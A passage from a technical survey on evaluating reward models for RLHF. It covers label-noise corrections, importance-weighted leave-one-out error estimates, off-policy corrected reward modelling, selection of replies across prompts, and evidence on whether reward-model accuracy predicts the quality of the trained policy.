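where bars denote averages and cov is the covariance. Suppose half the pairs are easy, with a label error of 0.1 and a model error of 0.05, and half are close, with errors of 0.3 and 0.25. The averages are again 0.2 and 0.15, but the observed error is 0.27 instead of 0.29. A developer who applied the simple formula would infer a true error of 11.7% when it is 15%.

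*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tests only on pairs with a clear preference, which reduces label noise. But the error then applies only to such pairs, and a policy often has to choose between replies of similar quality.

Shared habits among annotators are a more serious problem. Suppose annotators wrongly choose the longer reply in 20% of pairs, and the reward model learns to do the same. The observed error is then zero, although the true error is 20% and the formula would predict an observed error of 32%. Measuring agreement would not reveal this, because annotators with the same habit agree. Inconsistent standards can also encourage a model to learn cues like length. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that mixing pairs with opposite preferences tended to make reward models rely on spurious features such as text format.

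### Weighting left-out pairs towards a new policy

Even with perfect labels, the estimate applies only to replies like those in the training pairs. In an extreme example, Razin and colleagues trained reward models to prefer four handwritten replies that agreed with a statement over four that disagreed. Some models derived the reward from the language model's own token probabilities, and others used a linear head. Both kinds ranked every pair correctly on new prompts with the original replies, so held-out prompts of this sort could not have distinguished them. When the researchers paraphrased the replies, the models that used token probabilities ranked only about 2% of pairs correctly, while those with a linear head stayed at 100%.

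If the new replies at least overlap with the old ones, the developer can give more weight to training pairs that the new policy would be likely to produce. Write π₀ for the policy that generated the training replies and π for the new one. The importance weight of a pair is its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old:

v = π(A)π(B)/(π₀(A)π₀(B)),

where each factor is the probability of a whole reply given its prompt. The probabilities of the prompt and of the judge's choice cancel, provided that neither has changed. Importance-weighted leave-one-out then follows in three steps:

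1. Fit the probe without pair i. The pair is independent of the resulting weights, so its expected loss is the fitted probe's error on pairs from π₀.
2. Multiply the loss by vᵢ. The expectation sums each possible pair's loss times its probability under π₀, and the weight replaces that probability with the one under π. The result is the probe's error on pairs from π.
3. Average over all pairs, which gives (1/n) Σ vᵢℓ(m₋ᵢ), where m₋ᵢ is the left-out margin.

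The margins come from the formulas already given, so an unweighted probe needs no further fits. If the probe was trained with the weights, vℓ′ and vℓ″ replace ℓ′ and ℓ″ in the Newton formula and the Hessian. In the three-pair ridge example, weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 2 raise the leave-one-out squared error from 0.988 to 1.62, because the third pair has the largest left-out residual.

A few pairs can receive most of the weight, which makes the accuracy estimate less precise. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size, (Σv)²/Σv², which equals the number of pairs, n, when the weights v are equal. If the logarithm of v is Gaussian with standard deviation s, the effective sample size is about n·e^(−s²). With 10,000 pairs and s = 2, it is 10,000 × 0.0183, or about 183. The standard error of an accuracy near 71% then rises from 0.45 to 3.4 percentage points.

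For language models, s can easily reach 2. Suppose both replies have 200 tokens, and the new policy changes each token's log probability by an independent amount with a standard deviation of 0.1, which is a change of about 10% in the probability. The log weight is a sum of 400 such changes, so its standard deviation is √400 × 0.1 = 2. If the typical change is 15%, s is 3 and the effective sample is about one pair. This may not be visible in the sample's weights, because the pairs that matter most under the new policy are probably missing from the data.

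A developer who can collect labels would therefore do better to label a few hundred pairs of replies from the new policy. About as much information comes from 183 fresh pairs as from all 10,000 old ones when s = 2. Fresh pairs also don't require the reply probabilities under π₀, which are hard to obtain for a dataset such as HelpSteer3-Preference, where 17 models wrote the replies.

### Off-policy corrected reward modelling

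The same weights can be used to retrain the reward model. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, do this without collecting new labels:

1. Train a reward model on pairs from the initial policy.
2. Train the policy against it on 100,000 samples.
3. Compute the importance weights of the original pairs under the updated policy.
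4. Retrain the reward model with those weights, then resume policy training against it.

Policy training normally penalizes moving away from the initial policy. In each new round, Ackermann and colleagues instead penalize moving away from the previous round's policy, because the retrained reward model should be accurate near that policy.

They prove that weighted training approaches the best available reward model for the current policy as the number of pairs grows. Ordinary training may not if no setting of the reward model's parameters matches human preferences everywhere. However, their error bound is proportional to the largest importance weight, and its sampling term shrinks as 1/√n for n pairs. With a maximum weight of 100, keeping this term as small as with equal weights therefore requires 10,000 times as many pairs.

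The experiments used a larger reward model in place of human judges. The table shows how often it preferred the policy's reply to a reference reply. The baseline is standard training with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, except for the 6.9-billion-parameter model, where both columns show results from GRPO, a related algorithm.

| Task and language model | Standard training | Corrected, three rounds |
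|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The gains are large for summaries, but the importance weights may not explain much of them. In a separate single-seed comparison on Pythia 1B, standard training reached 59.6% and the full method 71.7%. Changing only the reference policy for the distance penalty, while keeping the original reward model, gave 67.5%. Two rounds of the full method gave 68.6%, which is only 1.1 points higher and well within the variation between seeds.

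The weights were also nearly equal, because Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power 0.001 to keep them from varying too much. A pair that is a million times more likely under the new policy therefore gets only 1.4% more weight. They tried exponents up to 0.03 and found no clear trend. The experiments are good evidence that the training procedure works as a whole, but they only weakly support using importance weighting to correct an error estimate for a language model.

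### Selecting replies across prompts

Accuracy within prompts does not measure how well a reward model selects training data from a pool of replies to many prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's protocol, Poolwise, measures the average human rating of the replies the model keeps and reports accuracy within prompts separately.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski ran a training experiment to isolate the part of the score that cannot be tested with pairs. For the replies to one prompt, the mean squared error between scores and ratings is the variance of the errors plus the squared difference between the average score and the average rating. They trained one version of each model on both terms, a second with the average ratings shuffled among prompts, and a third on the variance alone. They used five seeds for each version at two model sizes.

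The 0.6-billion-parameter models showed the same pattern as the 1.7-billion-parameter ones. The third version ranked 74.2% of pairs within prompts correctly, compared with 73.4% for the first, but the replies it kept were rated 0.095 points lower than those the first kept, on a scale from 0 to 4. Shuffling the average ratings also made selection worse, by 0.122 points for the smaller models and 0.111 for the larger ones. The first version's advantage therefore depends on having the correct average for each prompt.

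They also tested six released reward models without retraining them. They adjusted each reply's score by subtracting the model's average score on other replies to the same prompt. This doesn't change how replies to the same prompt rank against each other, but it lowered the average rating of the selected replies by 0.07 to 0.33 points. For the worst-affected model, half of the selected replies changed. The new replies had an average rating of 2.65, while the ones they replaced had an average of 3.31, which accounts for the whole loss: 0.5 × (2.65 − 3.31) = −0.33.

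Before this subtraction, the six models selected replies with average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33. Random selection would give 2.83, and selecting by the human ratings would give 3.73. Most of the models' shortfall from 3.73 came from keeping too many replies to some prompts and too few to others. Keeping the best number for each prompt, without changing how the models ranked the replies to it, would add 0.36 to 0.48 points. Correcting those rankings as well would add only about 0.05 more.

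Accuracy and selection don't always conflict. When the researchers trained on pairs from HelpSteer2, a later dataset, the version with correct averages was best at both. They also found no difference between language models fine-tuned on data selected with and without the subtraction, although they call that test preliminary, so any benefit to the fine-tuned model is still unproven.

### Whether a more accurate reward model trains a better policy

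Early evidence suggested that a reward model's accuracy is a poor predictor of policy performance. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between the two. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported a negative correlation between top models' scores on RewardBench, a widely used benchmark, and the performance of the policies trained on them.

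Later work shows that accuracy predicts downstream performance better for some uses of a reward model than for others. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models on choosing the best of 16 replies to each prompt. Accuracy on their benchmark correlated at 0.87 with average performance on the downstream tasks. This use is close to what accuracy measures, because the policy stays fixed and only the ranking within each prompt matters.

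Malik and colleagues found a much weaker relationship when they trained policies with PPO against 17 reward models. The lowest-scoring reward models produced worse policies, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good ones. Some high-scoring reward models did badly because they came from a different base model than the policy, or because their training prompts differed from those used for PPO. The paper concludes that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good training.

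Policy training uses the size of the score differences as well as their order. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that training is slow when a reward model gives nearly equal scores to the replies a policy is likely to produce. The minimum time for a given improvement scales as the variance of those scores to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold lower variance makes that minimum ten times as long. A perfectly accurate reward model can therefore train a policy more slowly than an inaccurate one. The variance also depends on the policy, so the best reward model for one policy may be a poor choice for another.

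Some ranking errors also do little harm. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that a reply scored below the policy's average usually doesn't become more likely during training, so a mistake about its exact rank rarely matters. In one simulation, an error even helped. The best reply had a reward of 1, a mediocre but initially more likely reply had 0.8, and all others had −1. With these correct rewards, the policy first concentrated on the mediocre reply and stalled. When the researchers changed that reply's reward to −1, the policy moved straight to the best one.

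They then trained four language models against 13 reward models each and used another reward model to supply the true rewards. The rank correlation between accuracy and the gain in true reward stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. They measured accuracy on the same prompts used to train the policy, so a difference in prompts cannot explain the weak correlation. A modified accuracy, which ignores ranking errors when the rejected reply scores below the policy's average, usually predicted the gain better, but its correlation was also below 0.4.

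The strongest recent result in favour of accuracy comes from robotics. *RoboReward* (2026) fine-tuned vision-language models to predict rewards from videos of simulated robot tasks, and found a strong positive correlation between accuracy on held-out videos and performance after reinforcement learning. But it measured accuracy by the absolute error of the predicted reward. Unlike pairwise accuracy, this measure penalises a model that ranks every attempt correctly but gives good and bad ones nearly equal scores, which slows policy training.
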